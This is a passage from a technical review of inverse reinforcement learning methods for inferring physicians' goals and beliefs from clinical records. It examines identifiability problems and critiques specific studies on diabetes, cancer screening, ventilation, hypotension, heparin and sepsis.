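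The appendix to *Where Do You Think You're Going?* shows that the researchers had little to infer. They represented beliefs as a mixture of 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters, then found that game speed mattered much more than the other six. For each player they used a model fitted to earlier players' games, and fitting to the player's own games later gave the same model. A shared mistake about one number is much easier to find than separate mistakes about 25 doses in 700 patient states. Clinicians probably don't all make the same mistakes, since surgeons who read identical cases gave very different estimates.

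### What would a known goal be in a hospital?

The method assumes that the real dynamics are known or learned separately, which is already difficult for patients. It also requires several tasks whose rewards the analyst knows. Reddy and colleagues say that it could in principle work with unknown rewards, but that in practice the correct beliefs usually become too hard to learn.

Surgical training comes closest to the game. A supervisor can ask a surgeon at a robot's console to touch a series of marked points as quickly as possible. The surgeon's movements would show how they expect the instruments to respond. Tasks on practice tissue could show how the surgeon expects that tissue to stretch and tear, although they may expect a living patient's tissue to behave differently.

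For physicians, a prescribed target could serve as a known goal. Trials of blood pressure targets in sepsis assign some patients a higher target than others. Suppose a patient's pressure is 60 mmHg. A doctor aiming for 65 adds 2 units of vasopressor, and one aiming for 75 adds 6 units. If both are trying to reach the target in one step, both expect the pressure to rise about 2.5 mmHg per unit. But a careful doctor may start with a low dose and increase it, because overshooting is dangerous. The analyst would then mistake caution for a belief that the drug is strong. Even a perfect estimate would only describe beliefs about the drug's effect on blood pressure, not survival.

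Researchers could also ask doctors to treat simulated patients and pay the doctors according to how many survive. This would set the doctors' goal, but they would have to choose without seeing each result, or they would start learning how the simulator works. They may also choose differently when no real patient can die.

### Asking doctors, and watching them learn

A more direct approach is to ask doctors what benefit they expect and use their answers as their beliefs, but the answers can be hard to interpret. In the American survey of clinicians, the typical estimate for warfarin could mean a benefit of 50 or 2.5 percentage points. For a doctor who treats 73% of patients and values an avoided stroke at 10, the first reading gives a burden of 4 and the second gives −0.75. The analyst would have to determine what the doctor meant to know whether the burden is positive.

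New evidence can also separate beliefs from burdens, because it changes what doctors expect without changing the drug's side effects. Suppose doctors treat 73% of patients before a trial, value recovery at 10, and then learn from the trial that the drug adds exactly 10 percentage points to the chance of recovery. Their later behaviour reveals the burden, and the burden reveals what they expected before:

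| Use after the trial | Inferred burden | Benefit expected before the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | −0.5 | 5 points |
| 50% | 1 | 20 points |
| 27% | 2 | 30 points |

This works only if the doctors believe the trial and nothing else changes. Suppose they had expected 20 points and the trial lowers their estimate only to 15. Use would fall to 62%, and an analyst who assumed they had accepted the trial's figure would infer a burden of 0.5 instead of 1. A new guideline or a price cut at the same time would also change prescribing. The analyst still has to know the value of recovery, or study enough such changes to estimate it.

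If none of this evidence is available, the analyst can report every explanation that fits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies this approach to AI systems, working out which actions a system might take in new conditions when its past behaviour fits more than one model of the world. For doctors, the equivalent would be a range of predictions about how they would respond to a new drug.

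### Modelling the diagnosis instead of the goal

*Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues, 2021) introduces INTERPOLE, a method that describes how a doctor's opinion about a patient changes with each test result and what the doctor does at each level of confidence. INTERPOLE does not infer a reward.

The first part models the doctor's belief $b_t(s)$, the probability the doctor gives to each possible condition $s$ at visit $t$. After action $a$ and result $z$, the belief becomes

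$$b_{t+1}(s') \;\propto\; O(z \mid a, s') \sum_s b_t(s)\, T(s' \mid s,a)$$

Here $T$ is how the doctor expects the condition to change, and $O$ is how likely the doctor thinks a given result is in each condition. Neither has to be correct. The second part gives each action a point in the space of beliefs, and the doctor is most likely to take the action whose point is closest to the current belief. The decision boundaries lie halfway between these points. INTERPOLE estimates both parts together from the recorded actions and results.

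In one experiment, Hüyük and colleagues simulated a doctor who trusts a test too much. The doctor declares a patient healthy once 90% confident. Healthy patients test negative 60% of the time, and the doctor believes that sick patients do so only 20% of the time. Each negative result therefore triples the doctor's odds that the patient is healthy, and two negatives take them from even to 9 to 1, or 90%. Sick patients actually test negative 40% of the time, so two negatives justify only 69% confidence.

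A competing method that first estimated the test's real accuracy put the doctor's required confidence at about 70%, while INTERPOLE correctly put it at about 90%. The difference matters because a hospital should correct the standards of a doctor who accepts 70% confidence, but should teach a doctor who misjudges the test how accurate it is.

The researchers had to supply some of the values that INTERPOLE would otherwise infer, namely the doctor's beliefs about how the disease progresses, how sharply the doctor switches between actions, and the doctor's opinion before any tests. They fixed the starting opinion because different combinations of starting opinion and trust in the test had fitted equally well. Nobody could supply these values with certainty for real doctors.

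### Ordering scans for dementia

Hüyük and colleagues also applied INTERPOLE to the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a study that followed patients with visits every six months. The decision was whether to order an MRI scan. The possible conditions were normal function, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. The records included a cognitive score from every visit. After filtering, the dataset had 1,626 patients, typically with three visits each.

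INTERPOLE predicted the scans about as well as a neural network trained only to copy decisions, with C-statistics of 0.60 and 0.61. Neither is much better than chance (0.50), so INTERPOLE's explanation covers only a small part of what determined who had a scan.

The researchers calculated from the fitted beliefs that 6.5% of patients were diagnosed late. These patients had missed a scan that the typical policy would have favoured, and a later scan made the doctor nearly certain. The researchers also estimated that 19% of scans were uninformative, because no likely result would have changed the doctor's opinion much.

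All nine clinicians who reviewed the output preferred a diagram of changing beliefs to a list of tests and results, and seven preferred decision boundaries to a reward function. But one questioned the medical premise, saying that guidelines recommend MRI to rule out other causes of cognitive impairment and that the worsening cognitive score had probably prompted the scan in the example. INTERPOLE had no state for those other causes, so a scan that ruled one out would count as uninformative. ADNI is a research study with its own scan schedule, so doctors may not have made some of the recorded choices.

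This objection is more about what the inferred beliefs mean than whether they are accurate. The INTERPOLE paper says that the method gives an interpretable account of how a person effectively behaves, not of their real intentions. Such an account can help a hospital find unusual cases to review, but it doesn't show that a doctor made a mistake.

### Choosing what to infer

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) places such methods in a common framework, in which the analyst fixes some of the factors that produce a decision in advance and infers the rest. Standard IRL fixes the beliefs and infers the reward. An analyst who can say what a doctor should aim for may instead fix the reward and infer the biases.

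Their example again concerns diagnosis. Suppose that a test is right 70% of the time and that half of patients are ill. One doctor waits for 90% confidence before diagnosing but thinks the test is right 80% of the time. Another judges the test correctly but settles for 80% confidence. Two positive results bring the first doctor to 94% confidence and the second to 84%, so both stop testing. A doctor with neither bias, who judges the test correctly and waits for 90% confidence, would wait for a third positive result.

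Jarrett and colleagues simulated doctors with these two kinds of bias and applied standard IRL to each. The true penalty for a wrong diagnosis was 3.6 times the reward for a right one. IRL estimated 2.7 times for the doctor who overreacted to evidence and 2.6 for the one with the lower threshold, so both seemed to mind mistakes less than they did. When the researchers supplied the true penalty and inferred the biases instead, they could tell the two doctors apart.

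Observing patients with different initial probabilities of illness can also help distinguish the two doctors. Suppose both see a patient who they know has a 65% chance of being ill before any test. After one positive result, the second doctor's estimate rises to 81%, which is enough for that doctor to stop testing. The first doctor's estimate rises to 88%, but this doctor needs more certainty to stop and so orders another test.

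For the ADNI patients, Jarrett and colleagues fixed the cost of a scan at 1 and the reward for reaching 90% certainty at 2.5. They then estimated a parameter $\beta$ for how much doctors overrate the information from tests. A small positive $\beta$ means strong optimism, and a very large one means none. The estimate was 3.9 for all patients, but 602 for those with a genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. They interpret this as doctors being less optimistic about the information from tests when patients are at higher risk.

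The three large values all correspond to practically neutral doctors, so the differences between them mean little. The contrast with 3.9 may be real, but it depends on the assumption that certainty is worth 2.5 for every patient. If doctors value an early answer more for some patients than for others, this difference in preferences will appear in the results as a difference in optimism. Jarrett and colleagues leave open how far such models can be identified.

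### Information that only the doctor had

A doctor's choices may also look mistaken because the doctor knew something unrecorded. The doctor who treats 73% of patients might be following a strict rule based on a sign that 73% of them show. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the soft-optimal policy by assuming that people always choose the best option, but that each option's reward includes a component only the decision-maker sees. The standard model draws a new value for this component at each step. That suits a passing distraction better than a patient's frailty, which affects every decision during a stay.

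Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how much lasting information of this kind would be needed to make the recorded choices look optimal. They first fit one reward to all patients by ordinary IRL. They then freeze it and allow each hospital stay $n$ its own adjustments:

$$r_n(x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_{k} \kappa(x,\mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}$$

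Here $\bar r$ is the shared reward and $x$ is the recorded state. Each $\mu_k$ is a location in the space of recorded states, and $\kappa$ decreases with distance from it. An adjustment $z_{n,k,a}$ therefore changes the reward for action $a$ only near that location. A penalty keeps the adjustments few and small. The sum of their sizes, averaged over stays, measures the missing information.

In a simulated navigation task, a hidden signal determined whether the agent turned left or right at one point. Ordinary IRL predicted 67.9% of the choices there, and the adjusted model matched 99.6%. The average adjustment was 1.2 with this single turn, 1.1 when one signal controlled two turns, and 2.7 when each turn had its own signal, so it reflected the amount of hidden information rather than the number of turns. In a cancer simulator, the average adjustment rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers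 hid more of the patient's condition.

They also analysed the 1,684 intensive care stays with low blood pressure that the study of inverse transition learning had used, this time with hourly decisions:

| Information supplied | Matched by ordinary IRL | Matched after adjustment | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
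| All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

Adding weak predictors barely changed the adjustment, while adding all the recorded variables cut it by more than half, as expected of a measure of missing information. The 89.4% is less impressive, because the method fits each stay's adjustments to that stay's own decisions. With 30 locations and four treatments, it can make 120 adjustments per stay, and the average stay has about 59 decisions. The penalty does keep most of the adjustments near zero.

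The remaining 5.63 could reflect the clinicians' beliefs or values rather than missing information. Benac and colleagues assume that the clinicians acted almost optimally, so they attribute whatever the shared reward can't explain to something the clinicians saw. But a doctor who overestimates the effect of vasopressors would also need an adjustment in favour of them. If the records identify the doctor, an analyst can check whether the adjustments vary by doctor or by patient. If one doctor's patients all need the same adjustment, whatever their condition, the doctor's beliefs or values are a more likely explanation than an unrecorded sign.

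## What have studies of physicians assumed, and what did they find?

Most studies that apply IRL to physicians estimate the dynamics from hospital records and assume that the physicians knew them. The inferred rewards often fit medical common sense (normal blood pressure gets a higher reward than low, for example), but the usual tests can't show that they are the physicians' actual goals. In the six main applications, nobody reports repeating the inference with a different dynamics model to see whether the reward changed.

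The field is small. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare Applications*, a 2021 survey by Chadi and Mousannif, described only four lines of work: diabetes treatment, the movements of robot operators and patients, mechanical ventilation, and sepsis.

### Diabetes records

In 2013, Asoh, Shiro and colleagues published *An Application of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Medical Records of Diabetes Treatment*, which analysed the diabetes care of heart patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital. Their data had 32,198 roughly monthly visits in 801 sequences. The state was the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over the past few months, sorted into normal, medium and severe. The actions were the 38 combinations of drug types that doctors had prescribed. They counted the transitions and added 1 to every count.

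The study assumed that the reward depends only on the state and that the three rewards sum to 1. The estimated rewards were 0.01 for the normal state, 0.98 for medium and 0.01 for severe. Taken literally, these values mean that the doctors wanted their patients' glucose to stay too high and considered a normal level no better than a severe one.

Asoh and colleagues found this counter-intuitive. They suggest that many patients were already at the medium level when they first came, so keeping them there may have been the best doctors could do. But limits on what treatment can achieve belong in the dynamics, not the reward, so a doctor who wants normal glucose but can't achieve it should still have a high reward for normal.

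Their likelihood formula suggests another explanation. In the standard model, the probabilities of all actions in one state add up to 1. Asoh and colleagues made the probabilities add up to 1 over all combinations of state and action:

$$\Pr(s,a) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{s',a'} \exp Q(s',a')}$$

This formula treats the patient's state as if the doctor had chosen it, so a reward fits better if it gives common states a high value. Patients were at the medium level in 65% of visits, so the formula would favour a reward for that level even if the drugs did nothing and doctors picked them at random.

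The best policy for the inferred reward also had little in common with what the doctors did. It gave four types of drug to patients of medium severity but only one to severe cases.

A more recent diabetes study, *Simulation Modeling of Clinical Decision Making for Personalized Policy Identification* (Ireddy and Kovalchuk, 2025), used 541 cases in which doctors rated a computer's prediction of a patient's diabetes risk. The states are stages of the rating, which cover whether the doctor understood the prediction, agreed with it and found it useful. The counted transitions therefore describe how doctors fill in a questionnaire, not how a disease responds to treatment. One of the study's two algorithms returned the same rewards for several different policies.

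### Cancer screening

In *Generating Reward Functions using IRL Towards Individualized Cancer Screening*, Petousis, Han and colleagues modelled decisions about 5,694 people in a lung screening trial and 4,131 series of mammograms. Each model has three states: no suspicious finding, an uncertain or benign finding, and cancer. The doctor can continue regular screening or intervene, for example with a biopsy.

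The models are partially observable because doctors can't see the true state. Each scan only changes the probability of cancer. The researchers estimated the transitions and the reliability of the scans by expectation maximisation, which alternates between inferring the hidden states and re-estimating the probabilities from them.

For the IRL step, however, they treated the state as known, because the records show who turned out to have cancer. The doctors didn't know this when they made their decisions. If a doctor ordered another routine scan for someone with a hidden tumour, the algorithm would treat this as a decision to leave a known cancer alone.

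Petousis and colleagues explain that states patients visit less often receive lower rewards, so cancer gets the lowest. The ranking is sensible, but rarity is a poor reason for it, because a rare but excellent outcome would also get a low reward. The models also leave out the main benefit of screening, since a patient diagnosed with cancer leaves the model whether the tumour was found early or late. In the lung trial, CT screening reduced mortality by 20% compared with chest X-rays, which is presumably why doctors screen.

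The researchers checked the resulting policies against actual diagnoses, which is a better test of usefulness than agreement with doctors. The breast policy and the physicians both found 97% to 100% of cancers, but the policy produced slightly more false alarms. The lung policy found fewer cancers than physicians at the first and third screenings and more at the second. However, a policy can detect cancer well even if the rewards behind it differ from the doctors' goals, and Petousis and colleagues acknowledge that more than one combination of rewards fits the problem.

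### Ventilation and sedation

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) studied when doctors take intensive care patients off a ventilator and how much of the sedative propofol they give. The study used 707 admissions from MIMIC-III, divided into ten-minute steps, after excluding patients who died or who spent less than a day on the ventilator. The state had 13 variables, and each action combined ventilator on or off with one of four levels of propofol.

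Yu and colleagues defined the reward as a weighted sum of seven parts based on hospital guidelines, such as keeping vital signs in a safe range. They first tried apprenticeship learning, but it didn't converge. They then used Bayesian IRL, which tries many sets of weights and favours those under which the doctors' actions have high long-run values. They calculated these values by training decision trees on recorded transitions, without specifying transition probabilities. The trees still had to extrapolate for actions that doctors rarely took.

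They compared the result with equal weights and with three random sets of weights, by how often each policy matched the doctors in 141 held-out admissions:

| Reward weights | Both decisions matched | Ventilation matched | Sedation matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 53.9% | 99.7% | 54.2% |
| Equal | 53.5% | 99.6% | 53.9% |
| Random, first set | 23.5% | 45.7% | 51.0% |
| Random, second set | 14.1% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
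| Random, third set | 17.2% | 34.9% | 54.1% |

The test is evidence against the random weights, but it can't distinguish the inferred weights from equal ones. Their results differ by 0.4 percentage points, or about 600 of the 150,100 test steps, which is fewer steps than in the average patient's stay. Yet the weights themselves are very different, with the inferred ones ranging from 0.02 to 0.28 and the equal ones all 0.14.

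The 99.7% match for ventilation is also less impressive than it looks. The state includes whether the patient is already on the ventilator, and the average test admission has more than 1,000 steps. If ventilation starts once and stops once, a rule that always keeps the patient's current ventilation status would be right 99.8% of the time.

Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors give more priority to stable vital signs (weight 0.26) and to limiting time on the ventilator (weight 0.28) than to oxygen levels. As printed, however, their formula adds the ventilator weight to the reward whenever a patient stays on the ventilator. A positive weight would then mean that doctors prefer to keep patients on it, the opposite of the stated conclusion.

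### Low blood pressure

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, wanted a reward that a doctor could read and criticise. They used records of 16,502 patients from MIMIC-III, with half-hour steps and 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. Adversarial IRL needs to run trial policies, so for their offline version they built a simulator from the records. To predict the effect of a treatment, the simulator finds the most similar recorded patients who received it and picks one of their next states.

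If there are too few such patients, the simulator includes less similar ones or uses the closest treatment that has enough data. This keeps its predictions realistic but, like the averaging rule in ICU-Sepsis, may give a rare dose the same effect as a common one.

The reward depends on blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate, each divided into three ranges. This gives 243 combinations, of which about 73 had a reward clearly different from zero. Low blood pressure, low urine output and a fast heart rate had low rewards. The most extreme rewards were similar each time the researchers ran the algorithm, but the order of the intermediate ones varied.

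Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez introduce the problem with an example in which doctors might forget to mention the goal of keeping the vasopressor dose low to avoid harm. The paper's reward depends only on the patient's measurements, not on the dose, so it can't include this goal.

### Heparin dosing

Heparin prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding, so doctors adjust the dose using a clotting test called aPTT. In *OMG-RL*, Lim and Lee (2024) inferred a reward from hourly records of intensive care patients who received heparin, with doses grouped into six levels. They trained seven neural networks to predict the next state and kept the best five. They then alternated between improving a policy on simulated patients and adjusting the reward so that the doctors' records scored higher than the policy's.

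The state included 16 variables but not aPTT, the test that doctors use to set the dose, so the inferred reward can't depend directly on it.

Lim and Lee checked the reward with a separate score that is close to 1 when aPTT is between 60 and 100 seconds and close to −1 otherwise. The policy's total on this score rose as training continued, and they conclude that the learned reward reflects clinical practice. But the check used patients simulated by the same learned model. If that model predicts heparin's effects incorrectly, the error affects both the reward and the check.

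Lim and Lee's policy also performed best when they trained it on 500 patients, with a total reward of 19.5. With 1,500 patients, the total fell to 12.7. They suggest that the records varied in quality, in which case it's doubtful that all of them show expert treatment.

### Removing unusual treatment

The assumption that every doctor acts almost optimally is hard to defend in a large hospital. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, tried to relax it for 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis from MIMIC-IV. They grouped patients' measurements into 200 states and proceeded as follows:

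1. Infer a reward from all patients by maximum entropy IRL.
2. At each step, compare the expected reward of the next state under the doctor's treatment, $r_{\text{chosen}}$, with that under the best treatment, $r_{\text{best}}$.
3. Score each stay of $n$ steps by $C = \exp\big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_t [r_{\text{chosen}}(t) - r_{\text{best}}(t)]\big)$, which is 1 if the doctor always chose the best treatment and lower otherwise.
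4. Remove the stays with the lowest scores, usually half of them, and infer the reward again.

The dynamics affect both the reward and the score. Bovenzi and colleagues don't describe how they estimated the transition probabilities, though with 200 discrete states they probably counted transitions. If confounding makes a necessary treatment look harmful, the doctors who gave it will get low scores. The score also covers only one step ahead, so it penalises a treatment that makes the patient worse at first and better later.

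Unrecorded information can have the same effect. Benac and colleagues point out that sensible decisions can look like mistakes if the records omit the doctors' reasons for them. Removing unusual stays could then exclude the patients who needed a less common treatment.

Bovenzi and colleagues found no relationship between removal and death in hospital for either disease. They point out that death is only one outcome, but the result does not support the idea that the removed patients received worse care.

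They also report that, for low blood pressure, Black patients would gain more than White patients from the consensus treatment, but in the paper's introduction they describe this as a finding about sepsis. The difference was in inferred reward, not health. It was 0.0098 on a scale where rewards run from −1 to 1, which is very small even if it isn't due to chance.

### Where the dynamics came from

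The table includes two studies from earlier sections, on surgical robots and antibiotics, for comparison.

| Source of the dynamics | Study | How the researchers checked the result |
|---|---|---|
| Given by the laws of motion | Li and Burdick, surgical robot | Prediction errors for experts and novices |
| Counted from records | Asoh and colleagues, diabetes | Likelihood; similarity to doctors' policy |
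| Counted from records | Ireddy and Kovalchuk, ratings of diabetes predictions | Comparison between algorithms and specialties |
| Estimated from records with hidden states | Petousis and colleagues, cancer screening | Cancers found and false alarms |
| Probably counted from records | Bovenzi and colleagues, low blood pressure and sepsis | Typical measurements in high-reward and low-reward states; deaths |
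| Drawn from similar recorded patients | Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, low blood pressure | Matching actions; one intensivist's opinion |
| Learned by neural networks | Lim and Lee, heparin | Clotting score in simulated patients |
| Learned by a neural network | Bica and colleagues, antibiotics | Matching actions; clinical plausibility |
| Avoided, using recorded transitions | Yu and colleagues, ventilation | Matching actions |

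Only the surgical study's dynamics came from outside the records. Each study in the table also uses a single set of dynamics for both what happens to patients and what clinicians expect. The Alzheimer's study by Hüyük and colleagues modeled doctors' beliefs separately, but it didn't infer a reward.

None of the six main studies of physicians reports inferring the reward again under different dynamics with the same patients, states and actions. Bovenzi and colleagues came closest, by changing how they grouped patients into states and how many stays they kept. They say that the main trends persisted, but some details changed. The average blood pressure in the 25 lowest-reward states was 47 mmHg at a threshold of 20%, 76 at 50% and 71 at 80%. These changes don't isolate the effect of the dynamics, because regrouping patients changes the states, and removing stays changes the behaviour that the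 reward has to explain.

Several studies could have tested directly, with little extra work, whether the inferred reward depends on the transition estimates. Suppose two patients with severe diabetes received the same combination of drugs and both improved to medium. Asoh and colleagues add 1 to every count, which makes the estimated chance of this improvement 3/5, or 60%. Adding 0.1 instead would make it 91%. They could have inferred the reward under both settings. Lim and Lee could have inferred a reward with each of their five networks and compared the five rewards.

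Some records wouldn't support such a test. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026) concerns children on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. The raw data don't show when clinicians changed the treatment, so the researchers infer it from changes in the patient. If blood oxygen rises from 50 to 100 mmHg, for example, they assume that the clinician acted to raise it. This inference may be adequate for imitating clinicians, which is the study's aim, but it would be circular for IRL. An action that failed to raise oxygen would not appear in the data, so every recorded action would seem to work.

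### Matching actions and convincing experts

Researchers most often check an inferred reward by testing whether the best policy under that reward matches the doctors' actions. A poor match shows that something is wrong with the reward, the dynamics or the planning, but a good match is only weak evidence for the reward, because errors in these can cancel out.

In the hypotension study, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez first trained a policy to copy the doctors, and it matched 73.7% of their actions. After IRL, the match fell to 71.1% with an unrestricted reward and 64.4% with the readable one. Choosing between these methods by action matching would therefore favor copying, which doesn't infer the doctors' goals. The researchers accepted the 64.4% match because they wanted a reward that a doctor could examine.

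That is a good reason, but a doctor's approval is also a weak test. The intensivist who reviewed the reward confirmed that higher blood pressure and urine output were the aims of treatment, but almost any reward that penalised low blood pressure would have passed this part of the review. He had expected the lowest blood pressure range to begin higher than about 47 mmHg, but thought the result could make sense, since a doctor might act at 55 to avoid reaching 47. This distinction between what prompts treatment and what the doctor wants to avoid is reasonable, but it also shows how easily an expert can explain an unexpected number. The review wasn't a formality, though, because he objected to some of the intermediate rewards, which gave creatinine more importance than blood pressure.

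Bovenzi and colleagues likewise report that, after pruning, the best sepsis states were closer to clinical norms. But the average patient in those states was breathing 100% oxygen, compared with 21% in ordinary air, and few doctors would call that a goal of treatment. The figure was almost as high in the worst states, so it may come from how the researchers selected or filled in measurements.

In a stricter review, doctors would see several rewards that match their actions about equally well, without being told which one the algorithm chose. If they couldn't identify that reward, their approval of it would be weak evidence for it. For the ventilation study, the inferred weights and equal weights would be a suitable pair to show them.

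### Rewards from clinical notes

Some researchers now look for evidence of goals outside treatment decisions. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, object that classical IRL assumes nearly optimal behaviour, while real doctors differ in expertise and follow different hospital rules. Their study, from April 2026, uses discharge summaries, in which doctors describe how a patient's stay went:

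1. A language model reads each summary and scores the stay from 1 (a sudden death that might have been avoidable) to 5 (a good recovery). It also rates from 0 to 1 how much the summary reveals about sepsis treatment.
2. The researchers form pairs of stays with different scores.
3. They train a neural network to give each state and treatment a reward, so that the better stay in each pair has the higher total. Pairs count for more if the scores are further apart and the summaries more relevant.

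Like the comparison of attempts in the electrocautery study, this step needs no transition probabilities. It also doesn't depend on doctors' forecasts, because someone can judge that a patient recovered well without knowing what a different dose would have done.

Tan and colleagues used 25,370 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries that a language model had scored, and they agreed with the model about as well as with each other (0.91 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). Compared with a reward based only on survival, the learned reward was more closely related to the number of days without organ support (a correlation of 0.48 against 0.38) and to the patient's condition at discharge (0.59 against 0.41), but slightly less closely related to death. When the researchers shuffled the scores between patients, these relationships almost disappeared.

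The scores are reliable, but it is less clear whose preferences they reflect. The researchers defined each score in detail in their instructions to the language model, for example by strongly favouring a 3 for a patient who survives but newly depends on dialysis. The clinicians who checked the scores used the same definitions. The reward therefore combines what doctors wrote with the researchers' view of a good outcome. Doctors also write summaries after they know the result, so a sensible decision followed by bad luck gets a low score.

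Confounding can also distort the learned reward. In the earlier example of 200 patients, treatment helped both severe and mild cases, but 67% of treated patients survived compared with 82% of untreated ones. Suppose the records omit severity, and we compare each treated patient with a random untreated one. When only one of the two survives, it is the untreated patient 69% of the time. A reward that fits these comparisons would be about 0.8 lower for treating than for not treating, even though treatment improves survival.

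Tan and colleagues use 48 variables to describe the patient's condition, which should reduce this problem but can't account for what the records omit. Their reward penalises high doses of fluids and vasopressors in patients with mild illness. This penalty is clinically plausible, but it could also partly reflect unrecorded reasons for giving those patients more treatment.

The dynamics matter again when Tan and colleagues use the reward to plan treatment. They trained a policy on recorded transitions and found that patients did better when their doctors' doses were closer to its recommendations, both in Boston and among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. Doses closer to the recommendations also tended to be lower, but this is nearly automatic when a policy often recommends little treatment. They describe all these results as associations rather than effects of the policy.

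*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes learning from another source of evidence, the cases in which clinicians override an AI system's recommendation. Here an override is a reason to correct the system, whereas in studies such as the peer comparison, a doctor who departs from the learned policy appears to have made an error. An override also shows one option that the doctor considered and rejected, which ordinary records rarely do. But the doctor may have rejected it because they had a different goal or predicted different effects, so an analyst would still need to know what the doctor expected.
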